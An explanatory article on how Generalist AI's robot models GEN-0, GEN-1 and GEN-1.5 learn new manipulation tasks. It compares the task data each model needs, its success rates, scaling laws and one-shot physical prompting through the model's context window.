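# Teaching Generalist AI's robots a new task: from GEN-1's hour of data to GEN-1.5's seconds

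## What Generalist AI's robot models are and how a robot is taught a task

Generalist AI, a company in San Mateo, California, builds robot foundation models. These are large neural networks that learn from recordings of many physical activities. People can then direct them to a particular task on a particular robot. Most of Generalist's published work uses two robot arms with grippers, working at a table on jobs such as folding boxes or packing phones.

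Generalist AI released GEN-0 in November 2025, GEN-1 in April 2026 and GEN-1.5 in August 2026. With each new model, a person has had to record much less before the robot can attempt a new task. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1.5 can attempt a simple task after one recording of 3 to 12 seconds, though with a lower success rate.

### Programming an arm and showing it what to do

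For most of the history of industrial robots, an engineer wrote a separate program for each task, so small changes in the work meant changes in the code. SiliconANGLE's *Robotics AI startup Generalist reportedly raises $200M* (2026) gives the example of an arm that places merchandise into boxes and may need an update when its operator switches to larger ones.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* opens with the simple job of putting a marker into a cup. To program a robot to do this, a programmer would fix the positions of the marker and the cup, or write software to find them, and then specify the approach, grip, lift and release. If the marker rolled a few centimetres, the gripper would miss it unless the programmer had planned for that.

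Andrew Barry, Generalist's co-founder and chief technology officer, used to work this way at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, where he helped teach the four-legged robot Spot to open doors. He explained in Automated's *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026) that each stage of opening a door had its own hand-written controller, which worked only from a certain range of starting situations. Cables and other flexible objects were harder to handle, because nobody could model their bending well enough to write code for it.

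In teaching by demonstration, recordings replace the program. Each demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task, with sensor readings matched to movements, and the network learns which movement to produce for a given set of readings. Barry calls this "programming via data collection". In one case, a robot that had to push a hose into a foam pad lacked a motion it needed. He repeated that motion for about two hours and trained a model overnight, and the robot could do it the next day. The network learns mistakes as readily as skill. When the people recording a task often missed the object and then grasped again, the robot learned to miss the object before grasping it.

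One of several ways to make the recordings is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while it records data from its own cameras and joints. The data come from the same body that will do the work, but every hour of recording requires a working robot with power in the right place. Generalist also objects that operators see the scene poorly, cannot feel the forces at the gripper and work with a time lag, which makes their movements slow and less fluid.

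Generalist's alternative is a device that records a person's hand motions. Barry describes it as gloves, and the GEN-1.5 announcement describes it as a pair of handheld grippers. A person using it picks up the marker and drops it into the cup at normal human speed, with no robot in the room. Generalist designs the device and the robot's gripper together so that they resemble each other, but the recording still contains no robot arm.

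Ordinary video would be cheaper still, but it doesn't record a hand's movements in a form that a robot can carry out. *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoid robots from the chipmaker Nvidia, arranges its training data as a pyramid, with web data and human videos at the base, simulated and other synthetic data in the middle, and recordings from real robots at the top. To use the videos, Nvidia's researchers had to train further components that infer the missing actions from the pictures. A handheld device makes that inference unnecessary, but it requires manufacturing thousands of devices and finding people to wear them.

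### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the context window

GEN-1.5 takes in video, other sensor readings, language and data on the robot's own position, and outputs 100 movement commands per second. A ten-second attempt at the marker task takes about a thousand commands. The model keeps receiving video as the robot moves, so it can follow a marker that rolls.

The model acquires most of its ability in pretraining, the long general training that comes before anyone teaches it a particular task. In outline, the model receives a stretch of recorded activity and predicts the movement that came next. Training then adjusts its weights (the numerical settings inside the network) according to the error. One measure Generalist uses for this error is the squared distance between the recorded movement *a*\* and the predicted movement *â*, written ‖*a*\* − *â*‖². Over enough recordings of laundry, packing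 and kitchen work, the weights come to capture how fingers close on small objects and how those objects slip, so nobody needs to have shown the model this particular marker or cup.

Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model to one task. The teacher collects task data, here demonstrations of markers going into cups. The training program takes a batch of demonstrations, measures the model's prediction error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and changes every weight slightly in that direction. Each such adjustment is a gradient step, and fine-tuning is a series of them. With the changed weights, the robot can do the task without seeing the demonstrations again.

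The other way to teach a task does not change the model's weights. A model's context window is the stretch of recent input that it can use at once, and in GEN-1.5 it is 30 seconds long. An operator can place one demonstration of the marker task in that window. If the demonstration lasts 12 seconds, 18 seconds remain for the robot's live sensor input. The model attempts the task straight away. Generalist calls this physical prompting. It is a form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. Once the demonstration leaves the window, the model retains nothing from it.

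A clip of a few seconds can only show the model what to do now; it cannot teach a robot from nothing how to grasp, touch and control things, according to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). Those skills have to be in the weights already, so the pretraining data deserve a closer look than the short demonstration.

### The company and its recordings

Pete Florence, Andy Zeng and Barry started Generalist in 2024. The Robot Report's *Generalist raises $400M to scale its general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists them as chief executive, chief scientist and chief technology officer. Florence and Zeng came from Google DeepMind. Florence helped create PaLM-E and RT-2, two early models that connected language and images to robot control, according to Dotson's *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (2026).

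Barry told Automated that the founders had known since about 2018 that people could record manipulation with handheld devices, but didn't know then how to use so much data. They found the answer in large language models. Generalist then spent its first year almost entirely on data collection, and built robots mainly to check that the recordings transferred to them. It buys its arms from other manufacturers and makes its own grippers.

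In June 2026, Generalist raised $400 million in a round that Radical Ventures led and Nvidia joined. The deal valued the company at $2 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026). Generalist's *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI* put the total raised by then at more than half a billion dollars. The company raised more in August, about a week after it released GEN-1.5. Its filing with the US securities regulator showed about $198 million raised of a planned $208 million, according to *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026) by the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi (智东西). The exact valuation was not made public, but it was higher than June's.

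Generalist at first gathered recordings by mailing devices to people with instructions such as "do your laundry", but many recipients were confused. Later it worked through partners with large workforces. Some wearers record while doing their regular paid jobs and get extra pay for it. Others earn money for wearing the device while doing whatever they like. Barry says the company tells all of them that they are training robots.

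| Model | Release | Pretraining | Robot data in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 hours of recordings | None |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | Over 500,000 hours of recordings | None |
| GEN-1.5 | August 2026 | Over eight months of continuous training; no hour count in the announcement | Not stated |

GEN-0's 270,000 hours would take about 31 years to watch nonstop. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the collection was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week when the model was released. Five months at that rate accounts for nearly all of the increase to half a million hours.

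The eight months given for GEN-1.5 is computing time, not an amount of data. In November 2025, Generalist's systems could already process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, fast enough to go through all of GEN-0's data once in four and a half days. The engineers also changed the model's architecture and training methods along the way.

In large comparisons, Generalist found that the quality and diversity of the recordings mattered more than their quantity. One comparison covered eight pretraining datasets, some with people doing prescribed tasks and some with people doing anything they liked. On tasks that demand dexterity, the worst dataset led to a prediction error about 5% higher than the best.

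The last column of the table matters when comparing the models. Generalist says it pretrained GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data, so GEN-1 had to learn both the robot's body and the task from its hour of robot data. For GEN-1.5, Generalist rules out simulation data in pretraining and describes recordings from homes, warehouses and factories, but does not rule out robot data.

The published material does not settle whether GEN-1.5's pretraining included any robot data. If it did, the part of GEN-1's hour that went into adapting the model to the robot's arms may have moved into pretraining, and faster task learning would explain less of the drop from an hour to seconds. If it did not, the result is more striking, because a model trained only on human hands at work would be controlling a robot arm without any change to its weights. The close match between the handheld grippers and the robot's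 own makes this possible.

### The GEN-0 scaling law

Generalist had a reason to expect that more pretraining would reduce the need for task data, and it came from an experiment with GEN-0. The researchers pretrained versions of the model on different amounts of data, fine-tuned each version on the same 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well it predicted movements in recordings that they had held back. More pretraining gave better predictions on all 16. The relation followed a power law:

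L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the size of the pretraining dataset, which Generalist counts in action trajectories, or recorded stretches of movement. L(D) is the prediction error on a given task after fine-tuning with a fixed amount of task data. The researchers fit the constants D_c and α to the measurements. D_c is the dataset size at which the formula gives an error of 1, and α sets how quickly the error falls as D grows.

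Doubling the pretraining data multiplies the error by 2^(−α), whatever the starting amount. If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling would cut the error by about 7%, and ten times the data would cut it by about 21%. Improvement never stops under such a law, but each equal step requires more data than the one before. The model also has to be large enough. Versions with 1 billion parameters (weights) stopped benefiting from new data early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

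The published formula has no term for task data. It holds the amount fixed, so each amount has its own curve. A robot with few marker demonstrations starts with a larger error than one with many. But with enough extra pretraining, its error can fall to the level the other robot reached with less pretraining. Generalist asked how much task data more pretraining can "buy", which can only be worked out by comparing the curves for different amounts of task data.

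Low prediction error also does not guarantee success, because one small mistake at the wrong moment can leave the marker beside the cup. Generalist therefore ran blind comparisons on real robots. With only 5.6 hours of task data, more pretraining raised the success rate, but the best results still came from combining the full pretraining with all the available task data, more than 550 hours. As of November 2025, the evidence supported the idea that pretraining could replace some task data but gave little indication of how much.

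In a spring 2026 essay for Generalist, Florence called the amount of robot data per task X and described the plan as lowering X while raising performance. One milestone was 99% success from about one hour of data, and the eventual goal was to need no task data at all. GEN-1 reached the one-hour milestone on several tasks. GEN-1.5 continues the trend, but it can also learn from a demonstration in its context window without fine-tuning. The scaling law, which describes a smooth fall in error after fine-tuning, did not predict this ability. Generalist did not train for it and was surprised to find it.

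### Who can use GEN-1.5

Generalist gave early-access partners GEN-1 on the day it announced the model. Access to GEN-1.5 was still restricted in mid-November 2026, three months after its release. On its home page, Generalist said then that it was "expanding access" and invited visitors to join a waitlist, but it gave no price or date. The published success rates for GEN-1.5 come from Generalist's own tests.

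## The data each model needed for a new task

Between November 2025 and August 2026, the smallest amount of task data in Generalist's announcements fell from 5.6 hours to 3 seconds. The success rate (the share of the robot's attempts that complete the task) also changed over that period, as did the tasks, the recordings and the teaching method.

| Model | Task data | Kind of data | Gradient steps | Tasks | Success rate |
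|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | 5.6 hours | Task recordings with language labels | Not stated | Possibly 16 task sets together | Below GEN-0's best |
| GEN-0 | Over 550 hours | Same | Not stated | Same | Up to 99% in certain cases |
| GEN-1 | About 1 hour per task | Robot data | Not stated | Servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes, packing phones | 99% on average |
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration of 3–12 seconds | Handheld grippers or the robot's own movements | 0 | Ten short tasks | 59% on average |
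| GEN-1.5 | 1 minute (about 10 demonstrations) | Demonstrations | 1 | One task held out of training | 66.5% |
| GEN-1.5 | 5 minutes (about 50 demonstrations) | Demonstrations, by people in the published example | 10 | Ten short tasks | 83% on average |

### GEN-0: many tasks in one dataset

GEN-0's 5.6 hours were 1% of the task data that Generalist had for it, which covered tasks ranging from building with Lego to packing fast food. With all the data, GEN-0's best success rate was 99%. GEN-1 later reached the same rate with far less data.

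It is hard to say how much less, because several tasks probably shared GEN-0's hours of data. In the scaling experiment, Generalist fine-tuned each version on all 16 task sets at once, and the robot trials seem to have used the same models. If the data was split equally across the 16 sets, 5.6 hours would give each set 21 minutes, and the full 550 hours would give each about 34 hours. A task set can also contain several jobs. Clothes Handling, for example, includes sorting, untangling, buttoning and hanging.

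On that reading, GEN-0's small dataset held less data per task than GEN-1's hour, so the step from 5.6 hours to one hour did not reduce the data per task. The proper comparison would then be between the 34 hours used for GEN-0's best results and the one hour used for GEN-1's.

In some of Generalist's direct comparisons, GEN-1 performed about as well as GEN-0 while using a tenth of the task data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps. Generalist does not name the tests, but they are better evidence than any ratio between rows of the table because the two models performed about equally well.

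### GEN-1: three tasks at 99%

Generalist announced GEN-1 on 2 April 2026. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) repeats the company's main claim, an average success rate of 99% on tasks where "previous models" achieved 64%. Those previous models were Generalist's own GEN-0 and not a competitor's. Generalist gives the results for three tasks:

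| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The averages of these three tasks match the published averages, so the 99% appears to be based on them alone. Generalist filmed six tasks, but for the other three it reports only long runs without an intervention (a person stepping in to stop, correct or reset the robot), not success rates. GEN-1 sorted car parts into kits for over an hour, folded 86 T-shirts in a row and packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row.

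The first column of results comes from a version of GEN-0 trained only on task data, so the difference between it and the GEN-0 column shows what pretraining added. Pretraining raised the success rate by 68 percentage points for boxes, 48 for vacuums and only 20 for phones. The amount of task data that pretraining can replace must therefore depend heavily on the task.

The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret. Generalist describes the comparison as like for like, but it used the November 2025 version of GEN-0, which the company had improved by the following spring. In March 2026, Generalist showed a newer version packing boxes at GTC, Nvidia's conference. The robot, a pair of Universal Robots arms on a wheeled base, was a type the team had never worked with.

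According to Generalist's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo*, the robot was doing the task two days after it reached the Boston office. It then ran throughout the exhibition hours without any data from the hall. Generalist doesn't report a success rate or the hours of task data for this demonstration. Still, the 64% may understate what GEN-0 could do just before GEN-1 replaced it.

### What else went into GEN-1's results

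Besides more pretraining and an hour of robot data, Generalist lists reinforcement learning, human guidance and new inference techniques, and says that these three raised performance on individual tasks.

In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training makes the movements from the better attempts more likely. A model that only copies demonstrations tends to work at the demonstrator's pace. GEN-1 can work faster than its demonstrations, which Generalist attributes partly to learning from experience.

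GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, counted from the first touch to the last fold. GEN-0 and π0, a model from Physical Intelligence, a competitor, each took about 34 seconds with identical boxes. GEN-1 packed a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0.

Generalist says little about the human guidance beyond calling it "multimodal", meaning that it came in more than one form. In robot learning, people often guide a robot by correcting it during an attempt or by giving it spoken or written advice. A count of recorded hours may not include the work of providing this guidance.

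Inference means running a trained model. A robot's surroundings keep changing while its network computes the next movement, so a slow or jerky response can spoil a well-planned grasp. Generalist trains its models to sense and act in continuous, overlapping streams, which it calls Harmonic Reasoning, and it changed how this worked in GEN-1. It also reworked how the model handles memory so that it could respond in real time, and made the arm control smoother. Such changes can raise the success rate without more demonstrations. Generalist therefore describes GEN-1 as a system, of which the model's weights are only one part.

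Generalist has not published results for GEN-1 with one of these ingredients removed, so the 35-point gain over GEN-0 could come mostly from better pretraining, mostly from reinforcement learning, or from a mixture that differs by task. It is also unclear how much of the hour was demonstrations and how much was the robot's own practice. Taken literally, "robot data" should include both, in which case GEN-1 learned from less than an hour of demonstrations. If the hour counts only demonstrations, the robot spent more than an hour on each task before reaching 99%.

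### GEN-1.5: how much data the shorter demonstrations save

Generalist tested GEN-1.5 on ten tasks, which IoT Tech News (2026) lists:

- taking money out of a purse
- twisting the lid off a glass jar
- folding paper
- stacking two cups
- sweeping up trash with a brush
- opening a book cover
- brushing a cube into a bowl
- turning a phone upside down
- unzipping a pencil pouch
- removing a vacuum pad

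With one demonstration in its context window and no training, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. After ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task, it succeeded in 83%.

GEN-1's hour of data is 12 times as long as the five minutes used with GEN-1.5, 300 times as long as a 12-second demonstration and 1,200 times as long as a 3-second one. The failure rate rises from 1% with GEN-1 to 17% with GEN-1.5 after five minutes of data and 41% after a single demonstration.

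The two GEN-1.5 averages are the easiest figures in the table to compare, because the model and the ten tasks are the same. Using five minutes of data instead of one 12-second demonstration takes 25 times as much recording and cuts failures by more than half. The method also changes, since only the five minutes of data alter the model's weights. A user choosing between the two methods can still compare their results directly. The five minutes of data produce 24 more successes per hundred attempts, but require about 49 more demonstrations and a short training run.

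The 66.5% from one minute of data falls between the other two results, but it comes from a single task. Generalist gives a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for the 59% average but doesn't say whether this is the spread between tasks or between repeated tests. If it is the spread between tasks, 66.5% would be an ordinary result for one task even without training. Generalist also found that in some cases a demonstration in the context window worked better than one to five gradient steps on the same data. How precisely these methods can be ranked depends on the number of attempts behind each rate.

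### Short actions and long jobs

GEN-1's tasks each involved several actions. To pack a phone, for example, the robot has to pick up the phone and fit it into its case, and the robot did the whole job more than 100 times in a row. Most of GEN-1.5's tasks consist of one action, such as opening a book cover, and Generalist calls them simple and short.

A longer job gives the robot more chances to fail. Suppose a job has five actions, each succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the job. The whole job then succeeds with probability *p*⁵. At 59% per action, the robot would finish about 7% of its jobs, and at 83%, about 39%. To finish 99%, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% on every action. Real robots can do better because they sometimes notice a failed grasp and try again. Even so, the gap between 59% on single actions and 99% on whole jobs is larger than it looks.

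Short tasks also need less recording time for the same number of demonstrations. GEN-1.5's five minutes hold about 50 demonstrations, or six seconds for each. Generalist has not published the number in GEN-1's hour. If each took 30 seconds, a little less than GEN-0 needed to fold a box, the hour held 120. GEN-1.5's five minutes would then be a 2.4-fold reduction in demonstrations, compared with 12-fold in recording time, and much of the saving in time would come from choosing shorter tasks. A single demonstration would still be a 120-fold reduction, compared with 300-fold in recording time.

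A 34-second recording of a box being folded would not fit in GEN-1.5's 30-second context window, so someone would have to fold the box faster or split the task into parts.

### Learning the robot's body

GEN-1's pretraining contained no robot data, so part of the hour of robot data used for a new task went into learning how the arms respond to commands and what the robot's cameras see. A second task on the same robot might not require relearning this, so it may have needed less than an hour of data.

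Generalist's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands*, from July 2026, gives some idea of how much a model has to change for new hardware. The researchers fine-tuned GEN-1 to use different tools in place of its usual grippers and measured how far the weights moved. They subtracted the original weights *W*₀ from the fine-tuned weights *W*_ft and expressed the size of the difference relative to the original:

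‖*W*_ft − *W*₀‖ / ‖*W*₀‖

The change ranged from 2.5% to 11.4%, depending on the tool. A power screwdriver required a larger change than a pair of tongs. Adapting to a whisk changed the parts of the network that process sensor readings far more than adapting to a peeler did, probably because a whisk's thin wires are hard to see.

For comparison, ten gradient steps on a new task change GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%. This fits the idea that a model must learn more to use new hardware than to do a new task. It doesn't prove it, because the models differ and longer fine-tuning usually changes the weights more, whatever the model is learning. Generalist could separate the effects of hardware and task by teaching GEN-1 one task on a robot and then measuring how much data a second task needs on the same robot, but it has not published such a test.

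Collecting GEN-1's hour of data required a robot, while a person can record a demonstration for GEN-1.5 with only handheld grippers. The saving in robot time could therefore be larger than 300-fold. However, Generalist's figure for GEN-1 counts only robot data, and the company does not say whether it also used handheld recordings of the same tasks for fine-tuning.

### Which tasks the figures cover

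An hour of data was enough for the tasks that Generalist chose to show. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% success on every task it attempted, and that some jobs would need a higher success rate or more speed to be useful. It does not say how many tasks fell short. The newsletter post *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asks whether GEN-1 reached 99% on nearly all the tasks that Generalist tried, half of them, or a fifth. If it was a fifth, an hour of data would not be enough for most customers' tasks.

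The same writer notes that box folding is the only task on which Generalist compares GEN-1 with another company's model doing the same thing, and that comparison is of speed. Nobody has published a test in which GEN-1 and a competitor's model receive the same hour of task data and attempt the same job, so the figures do not show whether GEN-1 needs less data than its competitors.

Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, called himself cautiously optimistic about GEN-1.5, GeekPark (极客公园) reports, but warned that success after one demonstration depends on how far the new task is from the pretraining data. Generalist says it did not build the tested tasks into that data. But the recordings come partly from people's homes, where jar lids and zips are common, and a model trained on hundreds of zips needs very little new data to open another. A few seconds might not be enough for an unfamiliar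 industrial connector. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the task as much as on the model, and any single figure for GEN-1.5 applies only to tasks about as familiar as the ten tested.

Testing GEN-1.5 on GEN-1's own tasks would remove several of these difficulties. The closest GEN-1.5 tasks are removing a vacuum pad, which may be one step in servicing a robot vacuum, and turning over a phone, but neither is the full job that GEN-1 did. The GEN-1.5 announcement, which was still Generalist's newest listed post at the beginning of November 2026, contains no success rate for folding boxes, packing phones or servicing a whole vacuum.

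The most useful version of that test would train both models on the same five minutes of phone-packing data, on the same robot and without reinforcement learning. If GEN-1 scored nearly as well as GEN-1.5, most of the apparent reduction in data since April would be due to easier tasks. If it scored far lower, the reduction would be due to GEN-1.5's additional pretraining and design changes.

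## Teaching from one demonstration held in the model's memory

Physical prompting, which produced GEN-1.5's 59% average success rate, starts with a recording.

### From recording to movement

Suppose a robot has to twist the lid off a jar. A person demonstrates the task by opening a jar once with the pair of handheld grippers, which takes a few seconds. The robot's own attempts can also serve as demonstrations, so an operator could save a good one and use it later.

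The operator selects the clip in a drag-and-drop interface, which inserts it into the model's context window. The model uses both the clip and the robot's live observations. As new observations enter the window, the oldest live ones drop out, but the clip stays.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey with 412 references, describe methods of this kind with one formula:

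A_t ~ π_θ(· | h_t, C_t)

A_t is the block of movements that the model generates at moment t, h_t is what the robot has recently observed and done, and C_t is the demonstration. π_θ assigns a probability to each block of movements the model could generate, and θ is the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes θ, while physical prompting changes only C_t.

Replaying the recorded path would not open the jar, because the robot's jar stands somewhere else and may be a different size. The model has to find the part of the demonstration that matches its present situation and adapt the movement that follows. Many models do this with attention, which gives each moment *i* of the demonstration a share of the total weight:

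α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The score s_i measures how well that moment matches the robot's situation, and the shares add up to 1. When the robot's gripper has just closed on the lid, the largest share should go to the moment when the person's gripper closed on it, just before the twist.

Generalist has not published how GEN-1.5 uses its demonstration clip, and Huang and colleagues leave that entry blank in their comparison of methods. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) studied how a smaller, open model called Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP) uses a demonstration. They trained it on computer-generated drawings and had it copy new drawings from one demonstration each. Its attention moved through the demonstration in step with the drawing. When the researchers erased part of a drawing halfway through, the attention jumped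 back from segment 11 of the demonstration to segment 7, which matched what was left on the canvas, and then advanced again. GEN-1.5 can also recover from mistakes during a prompted task, and finding the matching part of the demonstration in this way would explain how.

### What fits into 30 seconds

The clips and the live observations share one window. If the clips last d₁, d₂ and so on, the time left for live observation is

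30 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n) seconds.

| Clips in the window | Time they take | Time left for live observation |
|---|---|---|
| One of 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 27 seconds |
| One of 12 seconds | 12 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Two of 6 seconds | 12 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Two of 12 seconds | 24 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Five of 6 seconds | 30 seconds | None |

With two 12-second clips in the window, the robot can work for longer than six seconds, but only the last six seconds of its work stay in memory. This hardly matters for a zip, because the slider's position shows how much is done. It is harder to keep track when adding three spoonfuls of sugar to a bowl of flour. If each spoonful takes five seconds, most of the first has left the memory by the time the robot starts the third, and the bowl may look much the same after one spoonful as after two.

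A job that takes a person more than 30 seconds needs several clips, which the operator can swap while the robot works. Generalist filmed someone prompting the robot this way for two tasks back to back. Somebody has to decide when one task is finished and the next clip should go in. According to *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026), a robot agent makes tens to hundreds of decisions in one job, so it also matters which part of a demonstration it sees and when.

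Other researchers make the demonstration smaller. BPP keeps every recorded movement but only about one image per second, and its drawings got worse when Patel and colleagues kept fewer images than that. *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleICL, which condenses a video of any length into 128 tokens, the units of data that the network processes. In *RoboTTT* (2026), the demonstration changes a set of "fast weights" while the robot is in use, so the robot no longer depends on a fixed window. However, this gives up the main convenience of physical prompting, that the weights don't change.

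### What can serve as a demonstration

A recording from the handheld grippers is similar to GEN-1.5's pretraining data, and a rollout comes from the same robot that will do the task. Generalist also tried two kinds of demonstration that are less like the data the model was trained on.

One demonstration came entirely from a simulator. A scripted program, an agent trained by reinforcement learning or a person steering a simulated robot can produce such a clip. GEN-1.5's pretraining contained no simulated video or physics, yet the real robot carried out the task from the simulated clip, even though its hands and the objects' positions and sizes differed from those in the clip. Skills are usually transferred from simulation by training a model on the task in the simulator and then running it on a real robot, but GEN-1.5 had no training on the task in either setting. Generalist says this works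 for a subset of tasks, and for those a script could supply demonstrations without a person or any hardware.

In the other case, a person did the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot immediately reproduced it. Generalist says this works "in some cases". The device can't record a gripper's path when the person uses bare hands, so the model presumably has to infer the movement from the images. In an experiment with BPP, Patel and colleagues removed the movement data from the demonstrations but kept the images, and the model copied new drawings less accurately. The loss of accuracy may be small for tasks where only the result matters, such as turning over a phone.

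Generalist gives no separate success rates for simulated clips or bare hands, so the 59% average is weak evidence of how well either would work on a new task.

### Unzipping a pouch and taking out the money

An operator can also put demonstrations of two different tasks into the window together. Generalist recorded one clip of someone unzipping a pencil pouch and another of someone taking money out of it. Neither clip showed how to get from one task to the other. With both in its window, GEN-1.5 unzipped the pouch and then took out the money in one continuous sequence. It switched hands, and it repositioned its arms, changed its grip and corrected errors in ways that neither clip showed.

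Generalist suggests building longer jobs this way from a library of short clips, and calls the practice "physical prompt engineering". The company gives no success rate for the pouch sequence. If its two halves each succeeded 59% of the time, independently, the whole sequence would succeed about 35% of the time.

The pouch is a weak test of whether the model follows the order of its clips, because the robot has to open the pouch before it can take money out. Li and colleagues tested order with objects that a robot can put away in any order. SimpleICL followed the demonstrated order in 97% of attempts with snacks, 100% with cups and 90% with bags. So a robot model can learn order from a demonstration, but Li and colleagues showed the whole sequence in one video rather than combining separate clips.

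### Earlier robots that learned from one demonstration

People have wanted to teach robots by showing them something once for as long as there have been industrial robots. Generalist traces this goal to the 1954 patent for the Unimate, an arm that people taught by guiding it, and to MIT's Copy Demo in 1970.

In 2017, Yan Duan and colleagues published *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, in which they trained a network on pairs of attempts at the same task. The network received one attempt as the demonstration and had to produce the right movements in the other. Over many pairs, it learned to turn an example into actions. In the same year, Chelsea Finn and colleagues also taught robots from a single demonstration, but used it to update the network's weights. Huang and colleagues point out that "one-shot" describes only the number of demonstrations, not whether the weights change.

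The closest predecessor of physical prompting is the In-Context Robot Transformer (ICRT), which Letian Fu and colleagues built at the University of California, Berkeley. Fu (2026) describes it in his dissertation, *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*. The team joined several recordings of the same task end to end, treated the first few as the prompt, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict what came next. A person teaches a new task by teleoperating the arm through it, and the robot then does the task in a changed scene. The training set was small, with 1,098 recordings of 29 tasks and six basic motions. The team tested the robot on two of these motions, poking and pick-and-place.

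Duan's and Fu's teams both arranged the training data so that the network had to use a demonstration. Generalist says it didn't do this for GEN-1.5, which it pretrained on randomly chosen continuous stretches of recorded activity, without placing examples of the same task side by side. The model's training also included no cuts from a demonstration clip to the robot's live camera.

Generalist also calls GEN-1.5 the first model it knows of that can learn a wide range of dexterous tasks from one or a few demonstrations. That claim is open to dispute, because a month earlier Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had reported in *HOST* a 62% success rate on new tasks after a single human video, with no change to the weights. They tried their system on 50 tasks. But they had trained it for this purpose with paired recordings, while GEN-1.5 gained the ability without such training.

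### Why the ability might emerge

Generalist says the cause is hard to pinpoint and offers two hypotheses. One comes from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), a study of why language models can learn from examples in their input when nobody trained them to.

The researchers trained small transformers on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight characters with their labels, followed by one character that the model had to label. A character always had the same label, so the model could succeed by memorising the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the final character had already appeared three times with its label, so the model could also copy the label from earlier in the sequence.

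To see which method a model had learned, Chan and colleagues showed it two new characters with randomly assigned labels. Labels memorized in training were no help, and guessing would be right half the time. The models did better when more of their training sequences had been bursty, and when the training set had 1,600 different characters instead of 100. It also helped to give each character several possible labels but use only one of them within a sequence. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn to use the examples even with the same data and the same number of weights.

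Generalist also mentions Zipfian structure. In a Zipf distribution, the item in rank r appears with a frequency proportional to 1/r^s, so a few items are very common and many are rare. In the character experiments, more skew weakened learning from examples, but with s near 1, one model could both memorise common characters and learn new ones from examples. With equal frequencies, the models only learned from examples. Zipfian data would therefore help to explain how GEN-1.5 can have everyday skills and still follow a new clip, but not why it follows clips at all.

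Physical work plausibly has these properties. Someone who opens a jar while cooking may open two more within a minute and then none for a week. The same cup can be something to wash, fill or put away, much as one character can have several labels.

Generalist's other hypothesis is simpler. Because work is repetitive, the model may have learned to detect a cycle and continue it. GeekPark (极客公园) explains that a person who has driven one screw usually drives another. If a cycle takes six seconds, a 30-second recording holds five of them, and a model can predict the fifth much more easily if it uses the other four. Physical prompting would then work because the clip looks like the previous cycle.

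Jim Fan of Nvidia thinks recorded mistakes matter too, according to GeekPark. People fumble, adjust their grip and carry on, and a model that has seen this often may learn how to recover. Earlier robots had learned to fumble from such recordings.

The two hypotheses overlap, since any cycle is also a burst, but experiments on small models could tell them apart. A person who opens a jar, wipes the counter and opens another jar produces a burst without a regular cycle. Generalist could pretrain one model on stretches like that, another on regular cycles and a third on stretches where nothing recurs, with the same activities equally common in all three. If only the model trained on cycles could follow a clip, the result would favor the repetition hypothesis. If the model trained on irregular bursts did as well, cycles would be unnecessary. To test the Zipfian part, the researchers could make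 all activities equally frequent and see whether the model gets worse at everyday skills but can still be prompted.

An operator could run an easier test on the finished model by inserting a few seconds of unrelated activity between the clip and the live observations. The model should then fail if it merely continues the latest cycle, but still succeed if it looks up earlier examples. The pouch sequence slightly favours lookup, because one of the two clips must have come between the other and the live observations. This evidence is weak, though, because the model may have worked out what to do from the pouch itself.

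The experiments with BPP suggest that the number of different tasks in the training data also matters, a cause Generalist doesn't list. For a fixed number of recordings, Patel and colleagues got better results from many drawings with a few demonstrations each than from a few drawings with many demonstrations each. The error on new drawings kept falling until the training set had about 1,000 different drawings. This fits the finding that transformers need many different characters. It may also explain why the ability appeared at Generalist, whose searchable pretraining data contain almost 1.9 million scenes.

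In some experiments reported in 2022, models first learned to use the examples they were given, but later in training drifted back to relying on what they had memorized. Generalist has shown that GEN-1.5's prediction error kept falling during its months of pretraining, but not how the success of prompting changed. Testing saved versions of the model from different months would show whether prompting became less successful.

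### Reminding the model of something it nearly knows

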